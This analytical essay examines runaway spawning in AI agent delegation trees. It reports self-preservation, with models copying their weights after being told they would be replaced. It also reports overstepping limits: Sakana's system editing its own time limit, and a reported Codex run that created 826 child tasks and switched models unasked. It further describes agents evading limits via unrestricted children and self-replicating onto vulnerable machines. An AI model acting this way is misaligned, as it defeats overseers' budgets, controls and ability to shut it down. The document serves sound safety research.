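An endless review loop could work the same way. Suppose a correct report is worth $1,000 to a user, the draft has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, and each verifier halves the remaining chance. The first verifier is worth $5, the fifth 31 cents and the sixth 16 cents. If each verifier costs 29 cents, as a fresh child did in the invented audit, an agent that counts the cost stops after five, while one that cares only about a correct report has a reason to keep adding verifiers because each one further reduces the chance of a mistake.

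Omohundro also expects such systems to protect themselves by making copies, or "proxy agents" that promote the same goals, and spreading them across different places so that losing one matters less. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 talk, suggests that if designers gave a system an aversion to modifying itself, it might build a proxy to do the computations that it could not do itself.

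A child agent in a current harness would usually be a poor copy for this purpose, because a fresh child lacks information about the parent's wider aims and even a fork runs only as long as the harness allows.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom made informal arguments, while Turner, Smith and colleagues proved related results about a mathematical model called a Markov decision process in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The model has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

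Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the model, this is the agent's average prospect over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

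Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to any of $n$ states in one step and stay there has power $n/(n+1)$, the average of the best of $n$ draws. Its power is 2/3 with two states and 9/10 with nine.

The theorems apply to options in general. A state that offers a copy of every option another state offers, and perhaps more, has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under further conditions, choosing the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions.

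"Most" here refers to the share of ways to assign a fixed set of rewards to states. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can either shut down or settle in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters.

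This reasoning applies only to an optimal agent in a finite environment with enough symmetry between the options. It also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers choose rewards deliberately. Their claim that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others comes closest to describing runaway growth, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

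In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) shows how much the argument about shutdown depends on counting states. His example replaces the shutdown state with a closed network of nine harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Three states remain outside, so the highest reward falls inside the network in nine cases out of 12. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to lock themselves in. Someone could reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between the nine states and treat them as one. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

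Even if the theorems applied to language-model agents, they wouldn't predict wasteful spawning. An agent that spends half of a 2,000,000-token budget on 50 needless children has fewer options afterwards. An agent that sought power in this sense would be more likely to save its tokens, try to get a larger budget or avoid being stopped.

### Why limits must reach an agent's descendants

Stopping the first agent in a tree doesn't stop the growth if its children keep running. Suppose agents start an average of 1.1 children each, and a user stops the first agent just after it has started three. Each child is now the root of a separate tree with an 18 percent chance of growing forever, so the chance that at least one of them does is more than 40 percent.

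Other limits fail in the same way, because an agent can get around a limit by delegating to a child that doesn't have it. For example, if a harness bars a parent from the internet but lets its children go online, the parent can delegate a search and read the answer in the child's report.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. The paper also requires a safe AI to preserve people's ability to do this by creating new agents only if they are corrigible too.

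They then tested a proposal called utility indifference, which aims to remove any reason for an agent to press or protect its own shutdown button. Let $U_N$ measure how well the agent does its normal work, and let $U_S$ measure how well it shuts down. The agent maximizes $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

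The correction $f(a)$ depends on the agent's earlier action $a$. It makes the expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent won't sacrifice any of its normal work to change the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button.

But the correction also removes any reason for the agent to make other systems shut down. In their example, an agent on a construction project writes software to control heavy machinery. Suppose one version ignores the shutdown button and is worth 100 points for normal work. Another obeys the button but is worth 99, because the extra code took time to write. If someone presses the button, $U_S$ is −1,000 for the first version and 0 for the second.

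| Version | Normal work | $U_S$ if pressed | Correction $f$ | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The agent chooses the version that ignores the button, and a penalty of a million points wouldn't change its choice, because the correction would grow by the same amount. If it were creating child agents instead of software for machinery, it would create ones that ignored stop commands whenever that saved it any effort.

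Ordering the agent to make passing on the shutdown behaviour its absolute priority isn't a good solution either. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. If it used child agents for those checks, the safety rule could itself cause runaway spawning.

A harness can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't rely on the parent's goals. It can automatically apply depth limits, divided budgets and stop commands to every descendant. For complete coverage, it must also pass down restrictions on tools and network access, and the stop command must reach children whose parents have already finished.

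Automatic inheritance covers only the agents the harness starts. An agent that can run commands may be able to launch another copy of itself or schedule one to start later. The harness has no record of that copy and can't count or stop it. Builders can contain some of these copies with operating-system limits on the whole group of processes, but those limits don't extend to other machines. Whether a copy on another machine has limits depends on how the agent set it up, which is the situation Soares and colleagues analysed.

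### Three tests for a runaway tree

To distinguish resource acquisition from ordinary runaway spawning, it helps to ask whether the agent got more resources than anyone granted, whether the growth continued after the task was finished, and whether the agent chose growth as a means to its goal.

A tree can grow forever even when the answer to all three questions is no. Suppose a user approves unlimited spending on an open-ended research project, and the project's instruction file includes an instruction for every agent to delegate wherever it can. The agents have permission to spend the money. The task is never finished, so the growth can't outlast it. Each agent delegates because it inherited the instruction, not because it has worked out that a larger tree would serve it better.

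| Case | More than anyone granted? | Continues after the task? | Chosen as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research with an inherited instruction to delegate | No | No | No |
| Chain of agents that each pass on the whole task, within an approved budget | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's paperclip agent, checking its count again and again | Depends on the grant | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that exceeds its quota of copies to keep a service running | Yes | No | Yes |

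The first question is hard to answer if nobody recorded what resources were granted. A user who sets no limit hasn't clearly agreed to pay for 100,000 agents. An explicit budget settles the question, and investigators can compare it with the bill.

The last and hardest question is whether the agent added agents because of what it could do with them, since every useful delegation is a means to finishing the task. One test is to refuse a request to delegate and watch what the agent does next. An agent that was only following an instruction will probably do the work itself or report that it can't delegate. Looking for another way to get the same computing power is much stronger evidence of acquisition, though not proof, since a model may also retry or improvise out of habit.

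When runaway growth is wasteful, that is some evidence that it isn't resource acquisition. Omohundro expects a goal-seeking system to use its resources efficiently and move them to wherever they help most. A chain of agents that each pass on the whole task wastes them. An agent that deliberately gathered resources would probably produce a more orderly tree of subagents.

### How evaluators measure self-replication

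Evaluators have mostly studied self-replication, a more difficult kind of copying than spawning. They use the term to mean setting up a working model on another computer, which requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a machine powerful enough to run them. A provider can stop every child by closing the account, but that doesn't stop an independent copy.

In 2023 the evaluation group METR tested early agents on 12 tasks involving gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents could complete only the easiest ones. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which divides the ability to self-replicate into obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing a model on new computers and persisting there.

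*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of RepliBench tasks. This measure is generous, since an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time would also meet it if the attempts were independent. RepliBench also scores each part of self-replication separately, while a real attempt would need all of them to work in sequence.

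In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described models as unable to reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published results for the whole sequence of steps. They instructed agents to break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and install a working model there. The percentages they reported exclude runs in which the model refused.

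| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, because they have no access to their own weights. Some smaller open models copied their own weights, with a success rate of up to 33 percent. In one demonstration, an open model copied itself to a second machine, the copy there copied itself to a third, and that one copied itself to a fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

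The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and both companies have released newer models since. But each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, so success rates against well-protected machines would be lower. The agents also didn't have to rent computers, so the results don't show whether they could pass the identity checks.

Air and colleagues measured what agents can do when told to replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted. On the second question, they cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite Meinke and colleagues, who found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told they would be replaced.

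*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests that are closer to a delegation tree. In one, evaluators ask an agent to keep a service running as demand changes, which gives it a legitimate reason to add copies. In another, an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to reclaim resources. The evaluators treat it as a sign of risk if the agent ignores resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate. This is useful because it distinguishes permitted growth from growth that exceeds what the agent was allowed.

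The wider evidence on replication is still thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", because the two relevant studies pointed in opposite directions. They stress that the rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and that it doesn't refute the theoretical arguments. The review covers models older than those that scored high in Palisade's tests.

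### Whether the argument applies to language models

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily pursue resources just because they are useful. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may likewise have other goals that it won't sacrifice for more resources. This challenges the fourth premise, that nothing else in the agent's goal counts against acquiring them.

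The refusals in Palisade's tests partly support this objection. GPT-5.4 declined to take part in 46 of 82 runs, so it didn't simply do whatever served the assigned goal. But Claude Opus 4.6 declined in only 4 of 40, so refusal is an unreliable safeguard.

Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that agents, like people, may pursue smaller amounts, which anyone responsible for a delegation tree has reason to worry about. An agent that takes a few hundred dollars' worth of extra computing power doesn't threaten humanity, but its owner would still want to prevent this.

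Other critics question how strong the general tendency is. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. It finds some of the biases that Bostrom predicted, including one towards preserving the agent's desires, but a weaker overall case for catastrophe. Language models don't have random desires, since developers train them towards particular behaviour.

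The power-seeking theorems describe optimal agents, but trained models are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. This answers the objection that the mathematics applies only to optimal agents, but it doesn't show that a particular language model has a goal that more computing power would serve, or that the model would act on that goal.

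A trained model need not maximize anything. It may just have learned habits, such as delegating when a task looks long. But training can still produce a habit of acquiring agents, as it did when *Recursive Agent Optimization* rewarded the number of successful child agents. A badly chosen bonus caused the growth, not a general drive for power, but acquiring agents was still a means of earning reward.

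Calling the growth power-seeking would be a mistake for most runaway trees, and it could lead a team to the wrong fix. If a line in an instruction file causes the growth, someone can delete the line. A team that suspected a scheming model might replace the model instead, and the next one would read the same instruction and do the same thing. Conversely, a team that treats every large bill as a configuration fault may keep rewriting instructions for an agent that finds a new source of computing power each time.

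A builder can install most of the limits without knowing whether a tree is confused or seeking resources. A conserved budget stops either kind at the same total, as long as every token passes through the harness. A stop command that reaches all descendants also works on both, and a log of refused requests helps identify which kind of tree it was.

Codex's soft limit, an error message telling an agent to solve the task itself, is often enough for an agent that delegated by mistake, but an agent seeking resources has a reason to ignore it. Omohundro warned that such a system would treat barriers as problems to solve. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and then rely on it being unable to do so.

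Guarding against acquisition therefore requires further restrictions, such as preventing agents from accessing payment details and cloud credentials or changing their own limits. These restrictions can block legitimate work. An agent that manages a company's servers needs the authority to start new ones, so its owner has to grant some of the access that a resource-seeking agent could exploit. In that case, a quota enforced by the cloud provider is safer than one written in the agent's instructions, because the agent can add servers up to the quota but can't raise it.

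## Does deeper delegation repay its cost?

By default, Codex allows one layer of child agents and Claude Code allows three. If a second or third layer rarely improves the result, builders can rely on a strict depth limit and lose very little. If deeper trees produce much better results, a strict limit sacrifices that improvement, and builders have to rely more on budgets or trained judgement to contain the growth.

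A deep tree of agents can do well for reasons unrelated to its depth. It usually uses more tokens than a single agent, and the single agent might do just as well if it could think longer or make several attempts. The tree's agents work in parallel, so it may finish sooner, but one layer of children is enough for that. Depth itself helps only if a child gets work that is still too large or varied for one agent and does better by dividing it again.

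### How recursive language models work

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested several depths with a simple form of delegation. A recursive language model is a harness that keeps a long input outside the model's context window, as a variable in a Python session. The harness gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for reading parts of it. The model writes code to examine the text, and that code can call a language model on any part. The code stores the results in further variables, and the model receives only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.

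Suppose a user asks how many of 3,000 questions in a file are about places. The model can write a loop that sends 100 questions at a time to another model, collects the 30 batches of labels and counts them, so most of the file never enters its own context. A loop like this can make thousands of calls, while a parent agent that writes every task message itself can assign only a few tasks at once.

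At depth 0, the model has a Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can also call plain models, which read text and answer but have no tools. At depth 2, each call can start another recursive language model with its own Python session, which can call plain models in turn. Plain models aren't agents, so depth 2 is the first depth at which a tree can have more than one agent.

### Accuracy and cost at different depths

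Zhang and colleagues used four tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require combining facts from 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every line of a long list and then counting. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

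| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
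| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

For GPT-5, going from depth 1 to depth 3 made a large difference only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose by 18 points and the average cost by 6 cents. Such a small increase in spending can't easily explain the gain, but the test has only 20 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, depth 2 scored about the same as depth 1 and cost 44 percent less. It may have cost less because a child with a Python session can search its part and read only what looks relevant, while a plain model has to read everything it receives.

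Qwen3-Coder did much worse on OOLONG at depth 2 than at depth 1, but gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Its average over the four tests fell only slightly, from about 43 to 42. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors, which the model made far more often than GPT-5. At depth 1 only the first agent writes code, but at depth 2 every child can too, so errors have more chances to occur. If each of ten children independently fails one time in ten, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time. Newer models write code more reliably, so this penalty has probably shrunk.

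A few very expensive runs raise the average cost. At depth 1, the median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because some runs struggled to find an answer. The spread could be much wider at depth 2. On OOLONG, GPT-5's cost averaged $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. For 50 questions, 49 runs at 64 cents and one at almost $24 would produce those figures. A builder who looked only at typical runs would underestimate the bill, just as someone who looked only at typical branching trees would underestimate their average size.

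Some of the waste had nothing to do with depth, so better judgement can save a lot even when the depth stays the same. Without a warning in its instructions, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks. In one depth-1 run, it had already built an answer from its calls, but it repeated the whole process five times and then returned a different, wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive work, it made fewer mistakes and ran more than three times as fast.

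### A replication at depth 2

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang (2026) repeated part of this work with two other models. The retrieval test requires finding one item hidden in a long text and is much easier than OOLONG.

| Test and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Retrieval, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
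| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The second layer of delegation never helped, but each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70 percent on retrieval is a difference of three questions, which could easily be chance. Its zero on OOLONG without delegation is misleading because the model had found answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Some of the gain at depth 1 may therefore come from better formatting.

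The delay is a more serious problem. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per retrieval question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so higher token use doesn't explain the added time. Daren Wang found that in some runs the model made one call after another to check answers it already had. Running calls in parallel would speed up a large batch of separate calls, but not an agent that keeps checking the same answer.

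In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, since it asked for the numbers "for unknown", apparently because a search term was missing. Still, a child that receives a badly worded task without the surrounding text can easily misread it, and each extra layer adds another task message that can be badly worded or misread.

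Researchers still use shallow recursion. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, published in November 2026, describes recursive language models run at depth 1.

### What theory says about a fixed depth

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for depth. The argument applies to models whose context can grow only polynomially with the problem's size. Without recursion, such a model can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. With deep enough recursion, it can solve problems in EXPTIME, the larger class solvable in exponential time. But if the maximum depth stays fixed as problems get larger, recursion is no more powerful than a single model that manages its context, for example by summarizing it.

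This result supports letting the depth grow with the problem. It gives no reason to prefer a product limit of 3 to a limit of 1, because both are fixed. It also describes what a model could solve with unlimited time, and the hardest problems in EXPTIME need exponentially many steps, which no real budget would cover. On a task of ordinary size, an extra layer might help a great deal or not at all, and only experiments can show which.

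### When every child is a full agent

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* replaces the plain model calls with complete agents, down to a default maximum depth of 3. The parent can write a script that starts one child for each entry in a document and runs them all in parallel. The paper describes a document with 1,772 entries and 536,000 tokens. If each child used 20,000 tokens to start, as in the invented audit, the children would use about 35 million tokens before doing any work, or 66 times the length of the document. The parent can reduce this by giving each child a group of entries.

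The test used 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, on documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

| System, all with GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Model that receives the whole document | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | 64.38% |
| Codex as a single coding agent | 71.75% |
| Recursive agent harness | 81.36% |

The recursive harness scored 89.77 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The three baseline scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Because the recursive harness and Codex used the same model, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* attributes the ten-point gain to the harness. But its researchers didn't record exact token counts or running time for the GPT-5 test, so part of the gain may have come from using more tokens or running longer.

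The experiment also used a single depth limit. The questions involve classifying many separate entries, which a single layer of children can do, so the whole gain could come from that layer. The result is good evidence for giving children tools, but it gives no reason to let them start grandchildren.

*AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) proposes a harness in which a parent agent starts a specialist child when a coding task becomes too complex. The harness would compute a weighted score from the number of files that need coordinated changes, the complexity of the code, failing tests, how full the context is and how uncertain the model seems. The parent would start a child if the score exceeded 0.7, up to a maximum depth of 3.

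A table in the paper gives average use as 134,000 tokens per task, compared with 87,000 for a single agent. The completion rate rises from 45 to 67 percent, and the cost per completed task falls from $2.30 to $2.10. The paper presents these figures as experimental results, but they can't count as measurements because its conclusion lists building the prototype and testing it on the same benchmarks as future work.

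AgentSpawn's results also don't show that delegation would save tokens. Dividing tokens by the completion rate gives about 193,000 tokens per completed task for the single agent and 200,000 for AgentSpawn, so any lower cost would have to come from cheaper tokens. AgentSpawn sets a depth limit of 3 to prevent unbounded recursion, but the paper doesn't compare different limits.

### Comparisons at equal spending

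Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much more controlled comparison at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Their "centralized" team, in which one agent directs a single layer of others, is the closest to a delegation tree. The table shows how the average score changed relative to a single agent.

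| Task | Centralized team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can study news and regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent can combine their findings. The Minecraft task, by contrast, requires steps in a fixed order. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

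Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower scores when a single agent already scored above about 45 percent. The 45 percent threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores. The finding suggests that delegation becomes less useful on a given task as models improve, although people may then give them harder tasks.

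The experiment matched the maximum number of iterations, not total tokens. The teams' measured overhead was 58 to 515 percent, which Kim and colleagues equate to 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a useful rule that a team's gain counts only if the system it beat had at least as many resources. A single agent that does equally well with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain.

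By this rule, the Minecraft result is strong, because the single agent won even though the teams generally used more tokens. The financial result is less certain, because some of the teams' gain may come from using more tokens. Extra tokens probably don't explain all of it, since the teams also used more on tasks where they did worse than the single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, including this one, and found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could make several independent attempts and combine the answers, usually by a vote. The nine studies aren't a random sample, since six were sceptical audits, and most of their systems use debate or voting instead of nested delegation. But it's also easy to credit delegation for gains that come from extra attempts, because each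 child in a delegation tree is also an extra attempt at part of the problem.

In a new test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small model debated exam questions over three rounds. They used 19,571 tokens per question and scored 56.7 percent. A vote over 16 independent answers used 13,982 tokens and scored 58.1 percent. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so the debate's extra tokens produced no detectable improvement.

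In another of these tests, five agents each saw only some of the evidence about four candidates and had to choose the best one. They used 23,604 tokens per question and chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One call to the same model with all the evidence used 777 tokens and scored 92.5 percent. A stronger model would probably share the evidence better, but there is no need to risk dividing evidence that fits in one context. Recursive language models do best on inputs that a single context can't hold or handle reliably.

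*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams given the same number of thinking tokens, which models use to reason before they answer. In three model families, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. The paper explains this with a result from information theory. A message based on some evidence can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence itself, and may contain less. Each layer of delegation adds messages, so a deeper tree has more chances to lose a detail that the first agent needs.

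The experiments differ in what they kept equal.

| Experiment | Comparison | Kept equal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Depths 0 to 3 | Neither tokens nor cost, but average cost recorded |
| Daren Wang | No recursion, depth 1 and depth 2 | Neither tokens nor cost, but both recorded |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | Recursive harness and other systems | The model |
| Kim and colleagues | One agent and several kinds of team | Maximum iterations |
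| *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | One agent and several kinds of team | Thinking tokens |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Debate and independent votes | Total tokens, approximately |

None of these experiments varies depth under an enforced limit on total spending. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because GPT-5's average cost on OOLONG-Pairs stayed between 33 and 39 cents from depth 1 to depth 3. Recursive Agent Optimization adds some support for deep trees. Its trained agents delegated many levels deep on crafting puzzles and used far fewer tokens than a single agent, but the paper didn't compare deep trees with one-layer trees.

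The evidence supports a low default depth limit that can be raised when needed. One layer of delegation often helps when a task divides into separate parts. More layers have helped on a few unusually dense or deeply nested tasks, mainly with capable or specially trained models. A limit of 1 would have hurt results badly on those tasks, but only slightly on most of the tests here.

### Speed and overhead in one session

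Delegation can be worthwhile even if the answers are no better, because parallel work can save time. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes one Claude Code session with four child agents. Three of them finished in about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel took about 12 minutes instead of about 25. The fourth was still running when Garg stopped to examine the session.

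Two of the children worked on the same area of the program, so both had to learn its design and testing conventions. Twice, when the parent checked on its children, the tool returned a child's full transcript instead of a short status report. The transcripts added tens of thousands of tokens to the parent's context, where they stayed for every later step. The parent judged that these checks used more tokens than the duplicated work, but Garg had no token counts to confirm this.

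This is a single case, and Garg presents it as exploratory. All the speedup came from one layer of children. A second layer would have added time for each child to write new tasks, wait for the answers and combine them. It would have been faster overall only if dividing the child's work saved more time than that. A parent that grouped related tasks would also have avoided some of the duplicated work at the same depth.

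### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could run the same agents with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and give every tree the same budget in dollars. The harness would reserve the cost of each call in advance, so no tree could overspend. The single agent at depth 0 would also need to be able to use its whole budget, by summarizing its context, thinking longer or making several attempts and voting. All agents would use the same model and tools, because cheaper child agents would give the deeper trees an advantage.

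The tasks should differ in how they divide into subtasks. Labelling 1,000 separate lines needs only one layer of delegation, while tracing the effects of a database change may need several. A plan in which each step depends on the previous one shouldn't benefit from delegation at all, so it would serve as a check. If deep trees did better even on that plan, the cause would probably be something other than depth.

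The researchers would need to record the depth each tree reached, since an agent allowed three layers may use only one. They should also report the median cost and time, along with the figures for the slowest and most expensive runs. A second round with a larger budget would show whether deep trees had failed only because they used too much of their budget starting agents.

The experiment needs far more tasks than the 20 or 50 in some of these tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 60 to 70 percent, researchers need about 350 tasks of each kind at each depth. Three kinds of task and four depths would require 4,200 runs. These would cost $2,100 at 50 cents each, and a second round at $2 each would add $8,400.

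If depths 2 and 3 did no better than depth 1 on the database task, builders could keep a strict limit almost everywhere and lose little performance. If they did much better on that task but no others, a low default would still make sense, but the harness would need to reliably recognize such tasks and allow more depth for them. If they did much better on many kinds of task, a strict limit would sacrifice too much performance, and builders would have to rely on budgets and on agents that stop delegating at the right point.

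## What caused the recorded cases of runaway spawning and spending?

*The AI Scientist*, published by the Japanese company Sakana AI in August 2024, reports an early case. Its system used language models to propose a machine-learning idea, edit code to test it, run the experiment and write a paper. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that relaunched the file. Each new process launched another, so the number of processes kept rising until a person intervened. In other runs, when an experiment exceeded Sakana's time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

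Sakana reported these incidents itself and noted that it had run the system with very little sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the machine). The relaunches look like a programming error. They started more copies of a script rather than more agents, and they didn't help the experiment. An ordinary process limit would have stopped them. The attempts to extend the time limit are harder to judge, because they would have given the system more computing time than Sakana had allowed, and the extra time would have helped with its task. But the limit was in code the system could edit, and programmers routinely raise a time limit when a job runs out of time, so the system may have repeated a common fix.

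By 2026, people were reporting bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars from agents they had left running. The number of agents grew in only some of these cases, though people often use "runaway agents" for all of them. In the others, one agent repeated the same work or rented expensive machines, so a cap on child agents would have made no difference.

### Agents that multiplied

The clearest case of runaway spawning came from a hook that a developer had written, a command that Claude Code ran automatically whenever a session started. According to *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, a summary of the developer's post, the hook started two more Claude Code instances in the background. Each of those ran the hook too and started two more, so the number of new instances doubled every round while the developer was away overnight.

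A second summary, PulseAugur's *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, gives the charge as $600. Each instance was a separate program on the developer's machine, so, as with an ordinary fork bomb, the machine ran out of memory and froze, which prevented further calls to the model. On a large cloud server, the spawning could have continued until the account reached a limit. No model delegated work here, and Claude Code's depth limit would not have helped, because every instance started as the first agent of a new session.

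OpenAI's Codex allegedly ran up a much larger bill, an estimated $78,000, according to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026). Cross reports that a user asked Codex on 10 July 2026 to check the interface of one part of a product. The agent created 826 child tasks, and the work spread to login systems, usage metering, audits and release preparation. Codex also switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol without asking. The user had no spending limit or alert.

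Cross doesn't identify the user, explain what ended the run or include a reply from OpenAI about this incident. The figures are also hard to reconcile. One group of 104 child tasks reportedly accounted for 147.9 billion tokens in the local counters. At 50 cents per million, the invented audit's price for cached input, that group alone would cost about $74,000. At $2.16 per million, the average price in a well-documented OpenAI bill from the same year, it would cost about $320,000. So the estimate for the whole run makes sense only if nearly all the tokens were cheap cached tokens or if the counters included some tokens more than once.

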